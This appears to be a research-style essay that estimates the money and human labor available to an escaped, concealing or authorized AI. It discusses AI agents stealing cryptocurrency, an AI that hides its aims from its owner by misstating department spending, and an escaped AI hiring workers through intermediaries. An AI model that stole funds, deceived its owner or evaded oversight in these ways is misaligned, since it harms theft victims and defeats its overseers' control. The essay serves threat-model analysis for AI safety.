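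In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic published a simulated test of theft from programs that hold cryptocurrency. In the simulation, AI agents took $4.6 million from programs that real criminals had robbed after the models' training data ended. The agents also searched 2,849 recent programs with no known flaws and found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total, at a cost of $3,476. Models have improved a lot since then, so the profit would probably be larger now, but owners can run the same search on their own programs before a thief does.

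North Korea's record of theft is a doubtful guide to how much an AI could steal. A state has territory where its thieves are safe from arrest, and it can wait years before spending the money. It also has people who can show a passport or meet a broker. An escaped AI has no such refuge, and a company that finds it on its servers can switch it off. An AI can run many attempts at once, and each new copy starts with all of its skills, which makes stealing easier. But North Korea's advantages help it keep and spend what it has stolen. For now, North Korea's $2 billion a year is better treated as an upper limit for an escaped AI than as a forecast.

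Ordinary criminal groups are a closer comparison because, like an escaped AI, they lack a state's protection. A few enormous thefts make up much of the total they steal, so most groups take far less than the average. The AI would probably steal little, with a small chance of one very large theft.

### Three budgets

Three round figures cover the range: $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion a year. This table compares each with the markets and thefts described above.

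| Yearly budget | Share of Upwork's yearly volume | Copies working nonstop at $6 an hour, before hardware costs | Share of all cryptocurrency stolen in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.03% | 19 | 0.03% |
| $100 million | 2.6% | 1,900 | 3% |
| $10 billion | 260% | 190,000 | 290% |

The $1 million budget is reasonable for an escaped AI that earns its money. Based on the Remote Labor Index, an agent as good as Fable 5.2 could make that much from about 10,000 attempted jobs if it found the clients and prices didn't fall. Both conditions are uncertain, and no agent in these tests found its own clients, collected the money and paid for its own servers. The same budget is reasonable for a concealing AI in charge of a small company's spending.

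$100 million a year is a high estimate of the usable money an escaped AI could get, and it would almost certainly have to steal it. If a tenth to a half of stolen money is usable, the AI would need to take between $200 million and $1 billion every year, or 6% to 29% of all the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025. METR's example and North Korea's record show that this much money can be taken, but not that an AI could take it repeatedly. An AI that concealed its aims could reach this figure more easily if a large company put it in charge of a department's budget, because it could misstate what the spending was for instead of stealing.

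Only an authorized AI could plausibly have $10 billion a year to spend. That is almost three times all the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025 and more than twice what clients spend on Upwork. The AI companies' revenue is the main evidence that AI work can support such a budget, and governments and large firms already spend sums of this size on single programs. Owners or a government would have to give the AI the money. The largest budget given to an AI in the experiments described so far is the $100,000 Luna had for its shop.

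## How much work would the money buy, and who would do it?

A client who offers $20 an hour spends well over $20 to get an hour of finished work, because of fees, travel and failed jobs.

### From an hour's pay to a useful hour

If a worker earns $20 an hour and platform fees and payroll charges add 25%, the full cost of a paid hour, p, is $25. If the worker spends 60% of that hour on the task and the rest getting there or waiting, and 80% of tasks succeed, the yield, y, is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, or about 29 minutes of accepted work per paid hour. An hour of accepted work then costs $25 / 0.48, or about $52.

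An AI with $100 million a year, the high estimate for an escaped AI, might have half of it left for wages after buying materials. At $25 an hour for 2,000 hours, a full-time worker costs $50,000 a year, so $50 million pays for 1,000 workers, who produce 480 useful worker-years per year. Where the same work pays $3 an hour, a full-time worker costs $7,500 a year, so the money pays for about 6,700 workers, who produce 3,200 useful worker-years. The output is proportional to the budget. With $1 million a year, the AI gets about 5 useful worker-years at the higher wage and 32 at the lower one. With $10 billion, it gets 48,000 or 320,000, if that many people want the jobs.

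These figures set the direction factor, d, at 1.

Paying a fixed price per job doesn't avoid the waste, because a courier who needs an hour for a 35-minute errand will want an hour's pay. A fixed price does shift the cost of a failed job to the worker, but workers who expect to lose money on failures will ask for more.

### Replacing the assumptions with data

Twenty dollars an hour is a little low for manual work in the United States. The median construction laborer earned about $22 an hour in 2024 and the median electrician about $30, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At the low end, $3 an hour is above Brazil's minimum wage.

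The extra 25% is also slightly low. In the third quarter of 2026, Uber (2026) reported $29.5 billion of bookings for rides and $7.5 billion of revenue from them, or about 25% of what passengers paid. This is a rough guide, because bookings include items such as taxes and tolls. Taking 25% of the price adds a third to the driver's pay, so a passenger would pay $26.67 for the driver to receive $20. A year earlier Uber's share was 31%, which would have made the price $29.

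Direct employment costs even more. Private employers in the United States spend about $42 on benefits and payroll taxes for every $100 of wages, although the law requires only about a quarter of that $42.

Yield, the share of working time spent on the task multiplied by the share of tasks that succeed, is harder to estimate. Time on task has been studied best in ride-hailing. The economists Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger found in 2016 that Uber drivers in five American cities had a passenger for roughly half of their working time. The share is probably no higher for errands, since a courier also has to find the right door. Good data on success rates exists only for work on a screen, such as the psychology study in which 96% of participants produced usable results. Nobody has published a comparable figure for physical errands ordered by a stranger, so 80% is a guess. With half of the time on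 task and 80% success, yield is 0.4.

That yield suits one-off errands but is too low for steady jobs. Workers on ordinary building sites also wait for deliveries and redo bad work, and the worker-years recorded for past projects already include that time. If the AI's workforce is to be compared with those projects, y should reflect only the losses that an ordinary employer would not have. A laborer who turns up at the same site every morning loses little extra time, so a y of 0.8 seems reasonable.

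The table applies these values to $50 million of wages. The agency's 50% markup and the contractor's rate of $90 an hour are typical American prices. The yields for the agency and the contractor are my best guesses, because no one has measured them for an AI client.

| Way of hiring | Pay per hour | Full cost per hour | Yield | Cost of a useful hour | Useful worker-years per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
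| Errands through an app, United States | $20 | $27 | 0.4 | $67 | 375 |
| Laborer from a staffing agency, United States | $22 | $33 | 0.8 | $41 | 610 |
| Electrician from a contractor, United States | $30 | $90 | 0.9 | $100 | 250 |
| Errands through an app, low-wage country | $3 | $4 | 0.4 | $10 | 2,500 |

The two errand rows are about a fifth below the example. The agency laborer costs more per paid hour than the errand runner but much less per useful hour, because less of the time is wasted. The electrician's high rate also covers a van, tools, insurance and a boss who checks the work.

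### How much of the budget reaches workers

Half of the budget is a reasonable average for wages across a mixture of jobs, but the share varies widely from job to job. Wages might take 90% of a street-sweeping budget. As a rule of thumb, builders estimate labor at 20% to 40% of the cost of a building. In American factories, payroll is only about a tenth of the value of the goods shipped.

A $100 million construction project that spends 30% of its budget on agency laborers at $33 an hour could employ about 450 people and get 360 useful worker-years. A manufacturing operation with the same budget that spends 10% on labor could employ about 150 and get 120. For the kinds of work that would matter most to an AI seeking power, money therefore buys far less direct labor than in the example.

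Money spent on materials also pays workers. Steel comes from people who mine ore, run furnaces and drive trucks, and worldwide a little over half of all income goes to labor. An AI that buys a steel beam benefits from all that work without recruiting or supervising anyone. This applies only to goods that somebody already makes and will sell. Counts of the labor in past projects usually leave out suppliers' workers, so the smaller figure, for direct labor only, is the fair comparison.

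### How many people could an AI reach?

Ride and delivery companies have the largest pool of people who already do short physical jobs on instructions from an app. Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026) reports 9.7 million monthly drivers and couriers, who took home more than $24 billion in the quarter. That averages about $825 a month each, so many of them must work part-time, live in low-wage countries, or both.

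The number of trips gives a better idea of the hours worked. Uber was then handling 15 billion trips a year. If each takes half an hour of a worker's time, including the wait beforehand, they add up to 7.5 billion hours, or 3.75 million full-time jobs. Each driver or courier would be working about 15 hours a week on average. In the third quarter of 2026 Uber handled 4.06 billion trips, equivalent to about 4.1 million full-time jobs on the same assumption.

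DoorDash, the American delivery company, handled 993 million orders in that quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *DASH Stock Rockets After DoorDash Announces $17B Instacart Acquisition, Reports Upbeat Q3*. Set beside the other platforms, the totals look like this:

| Platform | Kind of work | Volume | Rough number of full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Rides and deliveries | 4.06 billion trips a quarter | 4.1 million |
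| DoorDash | Deliveries | 993 million orders a quarter | 1 million |
| Upwork | Work on a screen | $966 million a quarter | 77,000 at $25 an hour |
| RentAHuman | Mixed errands and online tasks | 295 places filled in a fortnight | 4 at most |

Many more people are registered for gig work, but that number is much less useful. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* counted accounts for online gig work, corrected for people who use several platforms, and estimated that there were 154 million registered workers. Web traffic suggested that about 52 million of them were active, although the chapter's conclusion gives 60 million. A 2022 survey in 17 low- and middle-income countries gave a total of 435 million, including 132.5 million people for whom gig work was a main source of work or income.

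The World Bank treats 154 million as a lower bound, because the first method misses much of the Chinese market, and 435 million as an upper bound. When its researchers compared the survey with labor force data for Vietnam and the Philippines, the survey's figures for main gig workers were close, but its figures including occasional workers were more than four times too high.

All of these people do work that is entirely online, such as labeling images or translating letters. The survey question excluded anyone whose only gigs involve driving, carrying or cleaning. The estimate therefore shows how many people are used to taking paid tasks from strangers through a website. Some of them would no doubt do physical jobs as well, but the estimate does not measure R for physical work.

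Registered workers also greatly outnumber active ones. The World Bank cites one earlier estimate that 8.6% of registered workers had ever done a job, and another that about a third had finished one project and at most 10% had finished ten or earned more than $1,000. The World Bank itself found that 37% were active on average, though the share varied widely between platforms. At rates of 8.6% to 37%, RentAHuman's 787,000 profiles would include 68,000 to 291,000 active workers. The site has so few jobs that even the low figure is probably too high.

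A rough estimate of R for an unknown client can start from the roughly 10 million people who do physical gig work in a given month. Suppose 1% of them would each spend ten hours a week on harmless errands for a client they can't identify. That is 100,000 people, or the equivalent of 25,000 full-time workers. Both the 1% and the ten hours are guesses, and the result could easily be five times too high or too low. But 25,000 is well above the 1,000 to 6,700 workers that $100 million would pay for, so an escaped AI hiring for simple errands scattered around the world would run out of money before it ran out of willing workers.

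Workers doing errands around the world can't put up a building together, because a building needs its workers in one location, with the right skills, in the right order. A city with a thousandth of those workers would provide 25 full-time places. For a project on a single site, R for an unknown client is more likely to be in the dozens than the thousands.

Even Uber, with its enormous pool of drivers, had too few to meet demand in several countries in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zacks' *UBER Q3 Earnings Call Highlights AV Expansion and Mobility Challenges* (2026). Uber's managers blamed fuel costs in Brazil and India and immigration-related pressures in Canada. They responded by spending more to attract and keep drivers.

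Higher pay would attract workers to an AI employer too, but it gets expensive. Suppose a 1% rise in pay brings in 4% more workers, which is within the range that economists often estimate for a single employer. Doubling the workforce then takes a rise of about 19%, since 1.19 to the fourth power is about 2. The employer usually has to give existing workers the same rise, so the wage bill goes up by a factor of 2 × 1.19, or nearly 2.4. An AI could save money by paying only the new workers more, but the saving would probably last only until the existing workers found out.

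Timing helps a little, because a client whose errands can wait for a slow Monday will find more idle drivers. On a typical Monday in Austin, Uber gets about 45% of its Saturday demand, and demand in its quietest hours is about 5% of demand in its busiest.

### Contractors and staffing agencies

Most people who need something built hire a contractor, who brings a crew, tools, a foreman and insurance, and who usually knows which other firms to call. The client deals with one company and may never learn the workers' names. An AI that hired a contractor would not have to recruit workers, assign their tasks or deal with absences itself.

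It also changes what R means. The United States has about 8.3 million construction workers, and a contractor can reach many of them through people it already knows, so a client with a credible project and enough money can reach them without knowing any. The client is limited by the number of firms with room in their schedules, and good firms in a busy region may be fully booked for months.

A staffing agency recruits, employs and pays workers but doesn't supply a foreman, so the client tells them what to do. About 2.5 million people in the United States were working through temporary agencies in 2025. Agencies usually charge the worker's pay plus 20% to 75%, so a laborer paid $22 an hour costs the client roughly $26 to $39.

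The AI could therefore commission labor by hiring a contractor, or direct it by hiring workers through an agency. It could also pay a human supervisor to instruct the agency's workers.

An AI might not need to coordinate many people to do something large, because it could hire contractors to manage the workers, as people who commission warehouses do. But contractors ask for drawings, permits, a deposit and somebody to meet on site, and an experienced builder may notice that a building makes no sense for its stated purpose. Contractors are also harder to deceive about quality, since they know what normal work looks like.

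### How fast people can be mobilized

The best-known test of speed took place in December 2009, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, put ten red weather balloons, each eight feet across, in places around the continental United States. It offered $40,000 to the first team to report where all of them were. A senior analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had called the problem impossible by traditional intelligence methods, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2011). A team from MIT solved it in 8 hours and 52 minutes with the help of nearly 4,400 people, who had signed up within 36 hours. (Rutherford (2013) gives 48 hours.)

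*Time-Critical Social Mobilization* attributes the team's success to a "recursive incentive mechanism". The first person to report a balloon's correct position would get $2,000, whoever had invited that person would get $1,000, the inviter's inviter would get $500, and so on, halving each time. However long the chain, the payments for one balloon add up to less than $4,000, so ten balloons could never cost more than the $40,000 prize. People had a reason to look for balloons, and even those who lived nowhere near one had a reason to recruit others.

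The participants contributed attention more than labor. If all 4,400 had searched for the full nine hours, they would have worked about 39,600 hours, or 20 worker-years, and the prize would have paid about a dollar an hour. Most of them surely did much less. They were joining a public contest run by a government agency, with a well-known university behind the team, and many probably took part for fun. The rate at which they signed up is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a stranger could hire roofers.

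The results also needed a lot of checking, because the team had to find ten correct answers among thousands of misleading tips. Popular Science's *MIT Harnesses Online Crowds to Beat Darpa Balloon Challenge* (2009) reported that Riley Crane, a member of the team, called false reports "definitely the biggest challenge". When a reward goes to anyone who claims to have finished a job, false claims arrive as quickly as true ones.

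*Targeted Social Mobilisation in a Global Manhunt* (2013) describes a later, harder contest, the US State Department's Tag Challenge. Teams had to find and photograph five actors playing thieves in five American and European cities, using only a mug shot of each, released at eight in the morning local time. The winning team found three. Recruitment through friends of friends can reach other continents in a day, but it doesn't reliably reach someone in the exact place needed.

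Ordinary businesses give a better idea of sustained hiring. Uber had 9.7 million drivers and couriers, 19% more than a year before. That is a net gain of about 1.5 million people, or more than 4,000 a day. Uber has a famous name, years of practice and an app that lets drivers start work as soon as their checks are complete. It claims that its network quickly brought out more drivers to meet demand during a blackout in San Francisco just before Christmas 2025. Staffing agencies can often send general laborers within a few days. A contractor may need weeks to price a job and months to start it, and permits can take longer than either.

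Speed therefore depends on how much the workers must know and whether they must be in the same place. An AI could probably get hundreds of people to take a photograph in an afternoon. Getting a hundred welders to one site takes a few months, and sending messages quickly would shorten only a small part of that.

### Who is the employer?

No legal system recognizes an AI as a person who can make a contract, sue or be sued. An attorney writing for JURIST argues that when an agent hires someone, the contract must therefore belong to somebody else, such as the agent's developer, the platform or the company that owns the account.

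Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can still make a contract for a person or company even if nobody reviewed the terms. Online shops depend on this every day. The law assumes that somebody is using the software and owes the money.

Whoever hires the workers takes on legal duties. An employer in the United States must check each new employee's identity and right to work, pay at least the minimum wage, withhold taxes and, in nearly every state, carry insurance against injuries at work. A business that hires an independent contractor avoids most of these duties but must report larger payments to the tax authorities. Construction usually needs permits, and wiring or gas work often needs a licensed tradesman.

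Closer direction can turn a contractor into an employee. JURIST's commentator points to the UK Supreme Court's 2021 decision that Uber drivers are "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. But an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026, and France's highest court reversed its earlier position in July 2025 after Uber changed its app. The commentator argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies the work, the stronger the case for treating the worker as an employee. An AI that guides people through every movement by earpiece would be an extreme example. Close direction lets an AI use cheaper workers, but it could also bring payroll charges that offset part of the saving.

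Complying with these rules is an ordinary business expense for an authorized AI. The company or government department signs the contracts, as Andon Labs does for the staff of its San Francisco shop, and the AI manages the people. A state that owns the AI can also change the rules, grant its own permits, or compel people to work for much less than the market wage, as governments do with conscripts. For an authorized AI, R is as large as the workforce its owner could reach without the AI.

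An AI that conceals its purpose from its owner has most of the same advantages. The owner's company is the employer, workers and agencies see a normal client, and the owner will generally have to honor contracts the AI made in the company's name. If the hidden purpose turns out to be illegal, guilt usually depends on intent, knowledge or recklessness, as the JURIST commentator notes, and the owner may have had none of these. A worker who didn't know the purpose may also be innocent. But an auditor could trace the work through the company's contracts, invoices and payroll records.

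An escaped AI has no one to sign contracts for it, so a worker it fails to pay may have nobody to sue. Careful workers will want the money first or a higher price, which raises p, and many will refuse, which lowers R. A registered company could stand in as the employer. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that gradually replaced all its people with machines while its paperwork stayed the same. But registration usually requires people at some point. British law, for example, requires every company to have at least one human director.

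Payment is another obstacle, especially where labor is cheapest. The JURIST commentator found that RentAHuman pays through ordinary cards and bank transfers, and when he signed up from Iran, he learned that its paid tasks were not available there. People without a bank account that accepts foreign transfers are hard to pay, and many of them live in countries where $3 an hour would be a good wage. A multinational company could therefore buy the 2,500 useful worker-years in the table's last row much more easily than an anonymous client could.

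Staffing agencies and contractors add their own checks because they pay their workers before the client pays them. They usually want a company's registration details and credit history, and a named person who can approve the work. An escaped AI that cannot provide these can hire only individuals and small informal crews willing to work for an unknown client, unless it finds a person to sign for it.

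## Does direction by an AI make physical workers less productive or more?

The worker-years calculated so far assume a direction factor, d, of 1, meaning that a worker gets as much done in a useful hour under an AI as under a competent boss nearby.

A job that fails because of the AI's instructions counts against d, and one that would also have failed under a competent manager counts against the yield, y, so that no failure counts twice.

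### Skill that is hard to put into words

The main reason to expect a d below 1 is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but cannot fully write down. Michael Polanyi, the Hungarian-British chemist and philosopher who made the idea well known, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is cycling, in which a rider stays upright by steering into each fall, along a curve that depends on the speed and the angle of the lean. Few cyclists could state that rule, and memorizing it would not teach a beginner to ride.

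In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. The design was in the scientific journals, but no laboratory he studied got a laser working from the articles alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one, and advice from a go-between who hadn't was not enough. Even the successful builders didn't know everything that made their lasers work. One wire had to be short, and theirs happened to be, but at first nobody realized that the length mattered, so nobody mentioned it.

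An AI that has read every manual but built nothing is in much the same position as the go-between, though the comparison may be too harsh. The laser was at the limit of what anyone could build, while most jobs an AI would commission are long established, and thousands of people have filmed themselves doing them. An AI can also compare a thousand examples of the same job, and might notice that the wire is short in every photograph of a working laser.

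Another problem is that a camera doesn't show how hard a mechanic is pulling on a wrench, or that a motor smells hot. The worker can describe such things, but a beginner doesn't know which ones matter, and an experienced worker who does know needs less direction. An AI may also lack simple facts about the place, as when the café agent ordered eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

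The most careful test of AI help with difficult hands-on work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They got safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone, with AI tools blocked, or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

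Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed that sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Because the numbers were so low, the researchers then pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the model after seeing the data, so this estimate deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

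Other results also suggest a modest benefit. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. The AI seems to have helped people start and continue the work more than it helped them finish it.

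The participants' behavior suggests why. When a task required exact specifications, the models often gave wrong ones, which a beginner would struggle to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work, and people who used the AI more didn't do better. By the last week, the AI group thought AI was less useful than they had in the second week, while the group without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

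Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. In a commentary for METR (2026), one of the researchers writes that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk from AI in biology. The researcher also warns that nobody knows whether trials like this one overstate or understate what AI can do, because participants may be slow to learn to use a model well and outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. Four new leading models came out while the trial ran. Much stronger models have appeared since, and there seems to be no published repeat with any of them.

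The 1.4 is not an estimate of d, because the comparison group had the internet rather than a competent supervisor, and the AI only answered questions, without watching or directing the work. A good supervisor would surely have helped much more than the internet did. If we guess that half of these beginners would have finished with an experienced scientist beside them, the 5.2% success rate implies a d of about 0.1.

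### Guidance at every step

Other researchers have tested systems that guide workers throughout a task. Many use augmented reality, in which a headset draws arrows, labels or pictures over the wearer's view.

*Enhancing performance in bolt torque tightening using a connected torque wrench* (2025) reports one of the largest gains. With headset guidance and a wrench that measured the force it applied, people tightened a set of bolts in 339 seconds on average, compared with 623 seconds using the conventional method. The number of people who made a mistake fell from 23 to zero. The system showed people where each bolt was and which one came next, so somebody already had to know the right order.

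Welding relies more on feel. Xu and Purnamasari (2026), in *WeldAR*, built a headset into a welding helmet, attached sensors to the torch, and gave 24 beginners live feedback on four measures of their technique. The beginners welded better with this feedback than after watching instructional videos, and some of the improvement carried over to tests without the headset. Sensors like these turn part of what a welder feels into numbers a computer can use. But somebody has to build them for each trade, and a worker hired for an afternoon won't have them.

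A more general system, described in *Generative Tutorial* (2026), uses AI to create pictures and short videos of the next step as it should look in the user's own surroundings. In a test with 24 people and four tasks, it improved the quality of their work and shortened the pauses they took to check that a step was right. Mistakes in the generated pictures affected how people understood the instructions.

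Across many such studies, headset guidance reduces errors more reliably than it saves time. *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (2026), a review of its use in manufacturing, finds that assembly and maintenance workers are faster and make fewer mistakes with headset guidance than with instructions on paper or a screen. But *Design and Implementation of the Transparent, Interpretable, and Multimodal AR Personal Assistant* (2025) notes that people took longer with it in several studies. The manufacturing review adds that most of the evidence comes from small laboratory studies, few of which measured the output of a whole production line.

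Nearly all these tests compare the new system with paper, a screen or a video. They show that live guidance beats a manual, but not that it beats a foreman. The comparison with a manual is useful for estimating what an AI gains by directing workers instead of sending them written instructions.

### Nurses who had never used an ultrasound machine

Medicine has better tests, because doctors can judge the results without knowing who produced them. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025), eight nurses who had never used ultrasound scanned the hearts of 240 patients in France and the United States. They had half a day of training, practiced on up to nine patients each, and then followed on-screen cues from AI software for moving the probe. A specialist without the software also scanned each patient,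 and five cardiologists rated both scans without knowing which was which.

All 240 of the nurses' scans were good enough for the four main judgments, such as the size of the heart's main pumping chamber. The nurses did less well on harder views. 78% of their scans were good enough to assess the large vein that returns blood from the lower body, compared with 98% of the specialists' scans. Across all ten views of every patient, about 90% of the nurses' clips met the diagnostic standard, compared with 99% of the specialists'.

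This is probably the best evidence that an AI can lend a skill to someone who lacks it. A nurse's scan took 23.6 minutes on average, but nobody timed the specialists, so the trial can't show how much less the nurses produced per hour. It also had no group of nurses working without the software. DESKi, the company that makes the software, funded the trial and employs four of its eleven authors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an earlier trial, of a different product, that had the same design and similar results. The review also points out that a usable picture doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis.

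Two small tests were less encouraging. In each, fourteen beginners had ten minutes of lecture and ten minutes of practice before scanning volunteers with and without AI help. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit* found that AI did not immediately improve their pictures of the upper right abdomen. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality* found that AI improved heart pictures taken by ten more experienced doctors but not those taken by the beginners. These tests used other software, so training may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, half a day of lessons and nine practice patients are a lot more preparation than twenty minutes, and an AI could expect neither from someone it hired for one errand.

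*Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of AI guidance for ultrasound, reports that randomized trials have also found that beginners work faster or take better pictures with guidance. It adds that most studies gave people little training and judged only whether the pictures were adequate.

### AI teachers against human experts

The closest match to d is a comparison between beginners guided by an AI and beginners guided by a human expert. Several such comparisons come from surgical training, where medical students operated on simulators.

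*Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2026) combined three randomized trials with 281 students and found no significant difference in technical skill between those taught by AI and those taught by human experts. The results differ so much between trials that the average means little. In one trial, students who learned from an AI tutor outscored those who learned from surgeons, while in another the surgeons' students did better. Two of the trials used a standard rating of surgical skill. The AI group scored 4.63 in one, compared with 4.40 for the human-taught group, and 3.90 in the other, compared with 4.20. The ratios of AI to human scores are 1.05 and 0.93, although a 5% higher rating doesn't mean 5% more work.

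A further trial, *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, assigned 97 trainees to live feedback from an AI, in-person teaching by an expert, or no live feedback. Blinded experts rated the AI and in-person groups similarly, at 4.30 and 4.11. On a second, composite score, the AI group was clearly ahead, by 0.27 over the group without live feedback and by 0.33 over the group taught by an expert. Taken at face value, those figures put the expert-taught group slightly below the group without live feedback, so the composite score may favor the particular things the AI teaches. The expert ratings are probably more reliable.

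These results put d close to 1 under very favorable conditions. Each system handled one kind of operation and measured every movement of the instruments inside a simulator. An AI that guides a laborer through wiring a shed sees the work through a phone camera and has to advise on whatever is behind the wall.

Distance alone seems to have little effect on performance. *Telestration with augmented reality in minimally invasive and robotic-assisted surgery* describes a 2014 comparison in which experienced surgeons mentored others during robotic operations, either in the room or from outside it. The remote mentors had live video and sound and could draw on the picture. Operating times, blood loss and skill ratings were comparable. Robotic surgery suits remote mentoring because the operating surgeon also works from video, so the mentor misses little by being elsewhere. In *Smart glasses-assisted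 telementoring in inguinal hernia repair*, every remote mentor had already taught the trainee in person, which an AI hiring strangers can't have done.

### The case for a large gain

The argument for a d well above 1 starts from how badly most work is organized. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that by directing human labor, AI could raise the world's physical output about tenfold. They expect this to happen before robots can replace the workers. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and an AI would use the recordings to advise each of them in real time, improve how whole factories run, and coordinate many people on complicated projects.

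The tenfold figure is the product of three estimates:

- Individual workers would become about 2 times as productive. In studies of mostly manual jobs, one standard deviation in performance is worth about 20% of average output, so a worker three standard deviations above average produces 1.6 times as much as the average worker. A similar study gives 1.9.
- Better-run organizations would add a factor of about 3. Studies of firms suggest that one two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive.
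- The number of manual workers would increase about 2 times, as people whose desk jobs AI had taken over moved into physical work.

These gains multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. They call the note rough and say they are unsure how large each gain would be.

The last factor doesn't belong in d because it increases the number of workers, which the formula already counts in N, without changing each worker's output. Without this factor, the estimate for d is about 6.

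The factor for individual workers assumes that instruction can bring an average person up to the level of roughly the best in 700. The best workers are good partly because of strength, stamina, practice and care, which instruction doesn't directly supply. Davidson and Hadshar, replying to a comment on the note, accept that instruction alone may not be enough. Another commenter worried that the factor is too low, because the very best workers may be many times better than average rather than twice as good. This matters only if AI can turn ordinary workers into the very best ones, and there is little evidence that it can. The manufacturing review mentioned above found that training with headsets produced a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations. If a standard deviation is worth 20% of output, that is a gain of about 12%, far below the doubling that the factor assumes. The 12% is only a rough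 guide, because scores in a training test may not vary as much or as little as output on the job.

Workers may also do more when a machine gives the orders. In a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, Bing Bai, Hengchen Dai and colleagues ran an experiment in which half of the workers got their lists of goods to collect from a machine and half got them from a person, though the same rule produced both sets of lists. Workers who got their lists from the machine collected goods 16% to 18% faster and thought the system was fairer. The experiment lasted 15 days, so the effect could fade, but it suggests that in at least some jobs people mind a machine's orders less than Lee expects.

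The factor for better-run organizations partly reflects other advantages, since productive firms usually have better equipment, locations and staff as well as better managers. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by counting two standard deviations for firms instead of three. But a firm that chooses and trains good workers already gets part of the gain from better workers, so multiplying this factor by the one for better workers counts some of that gain twice.

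Equipment capacity also limits the gains. Another commenter pointed out that metal and chemical plants typically run day and night already, so better instructions wouldn't get much more out of them. Most mining also goes on around the clock, though the commenter thought better workers might raise its output. The commenter put light manufacturing at about 100 of the week's 168 hours, so running these factories without a break would multiply their output by at most 1.7. Most of that gain would come from hiring more shifts, which again raises N and not d. The commenter saw more room for improvement in repairs and maintenance, where people spend much of their time finding out what is wrong.

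The estimate may be too low for poor countries, as another commenter argued. If an AI could train low-paid workers to produce as much as well-paid ones, it could get rich-country output for a few dollars an hour. Davidson and Hadshar accept that their figure fits the United States better than other countries. But much of the productivity gap between countries comes from differences in roads, power, machines and institutions, which an AI that only gives instructions does not provide.

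### What better management did in Indian textile plants

Around 2008, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested the effect of better management by offering textile companies near Mumbai free help from an international consulting firm. The consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at 20 plants, then four more months helping managers make improvements at 14 of them, chosen at random. Most of the improvements were simple, such as recording why each loom had stopped, keeping the yarn stores in order, and holding a short daily meeting about defects.

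Productivity in those 14 plants rose by about 17% in the first year compared with the others, mostly through fewer defects, smaller inventories and more output from the same machines. That is a large improvement for ordinary advice, but far below the threefold gain that Davidson and Hadshar attribute to better-run organizations.

The plants had been badly run, with tools lying about and records missing. Since d compares the AI with a competent local manager, an AI that replaced one would gain less than 17% from such improvements. The experiment may also understate what an AI could do, because the consultants were there for five months and the owners could ignore them. When the researchers went back about nine years later, the plants had dropped about half of the new practices, partly because the managers who knew them had left. If it followed up better than the shop agent, which let an employee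 arrive late 17 times, an AI in charge of a plant could keep the practices going and add more.

A second test of the factor is how much of the productivity gap between good and bad firms comes from management. Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen put that share at about 30%. Because productivity gains multiply, 30% of a threefold gap is 3 to the power of 0.3, so management alone would make an average firm about 1.4 times as productive.

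These figures imply a productivity multiplier of about 1.3 to 1.7 for whole organizations. The low end compounds the 12% gain for individual workers with the 17% gain in the textile plants. The high end raises the average worker by a full standard deviation, a gain of 20%, and multiplies that by 1.4. Both ends assume an AI that manages well and use average management as the baseline, so they somewhat overstate d.

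### Who could get such a gain

Even a factor of 1.3 requires more cooperation, over a longer time, than an unauthorized AI could get. The AI needs workers who stay long enough to learn, permission to record people at work, and authority to change how a plant runs. Reaching Davidson and Hadshar's larger figure would also require millions of office workers to take up manual jobs. They say AI direction could in principle spread quickly, depending on regulation and how fast people adapt. But firms usually take years to adopt even cheap, well-known improvements, as was the case at the textile plants before the consultants came.

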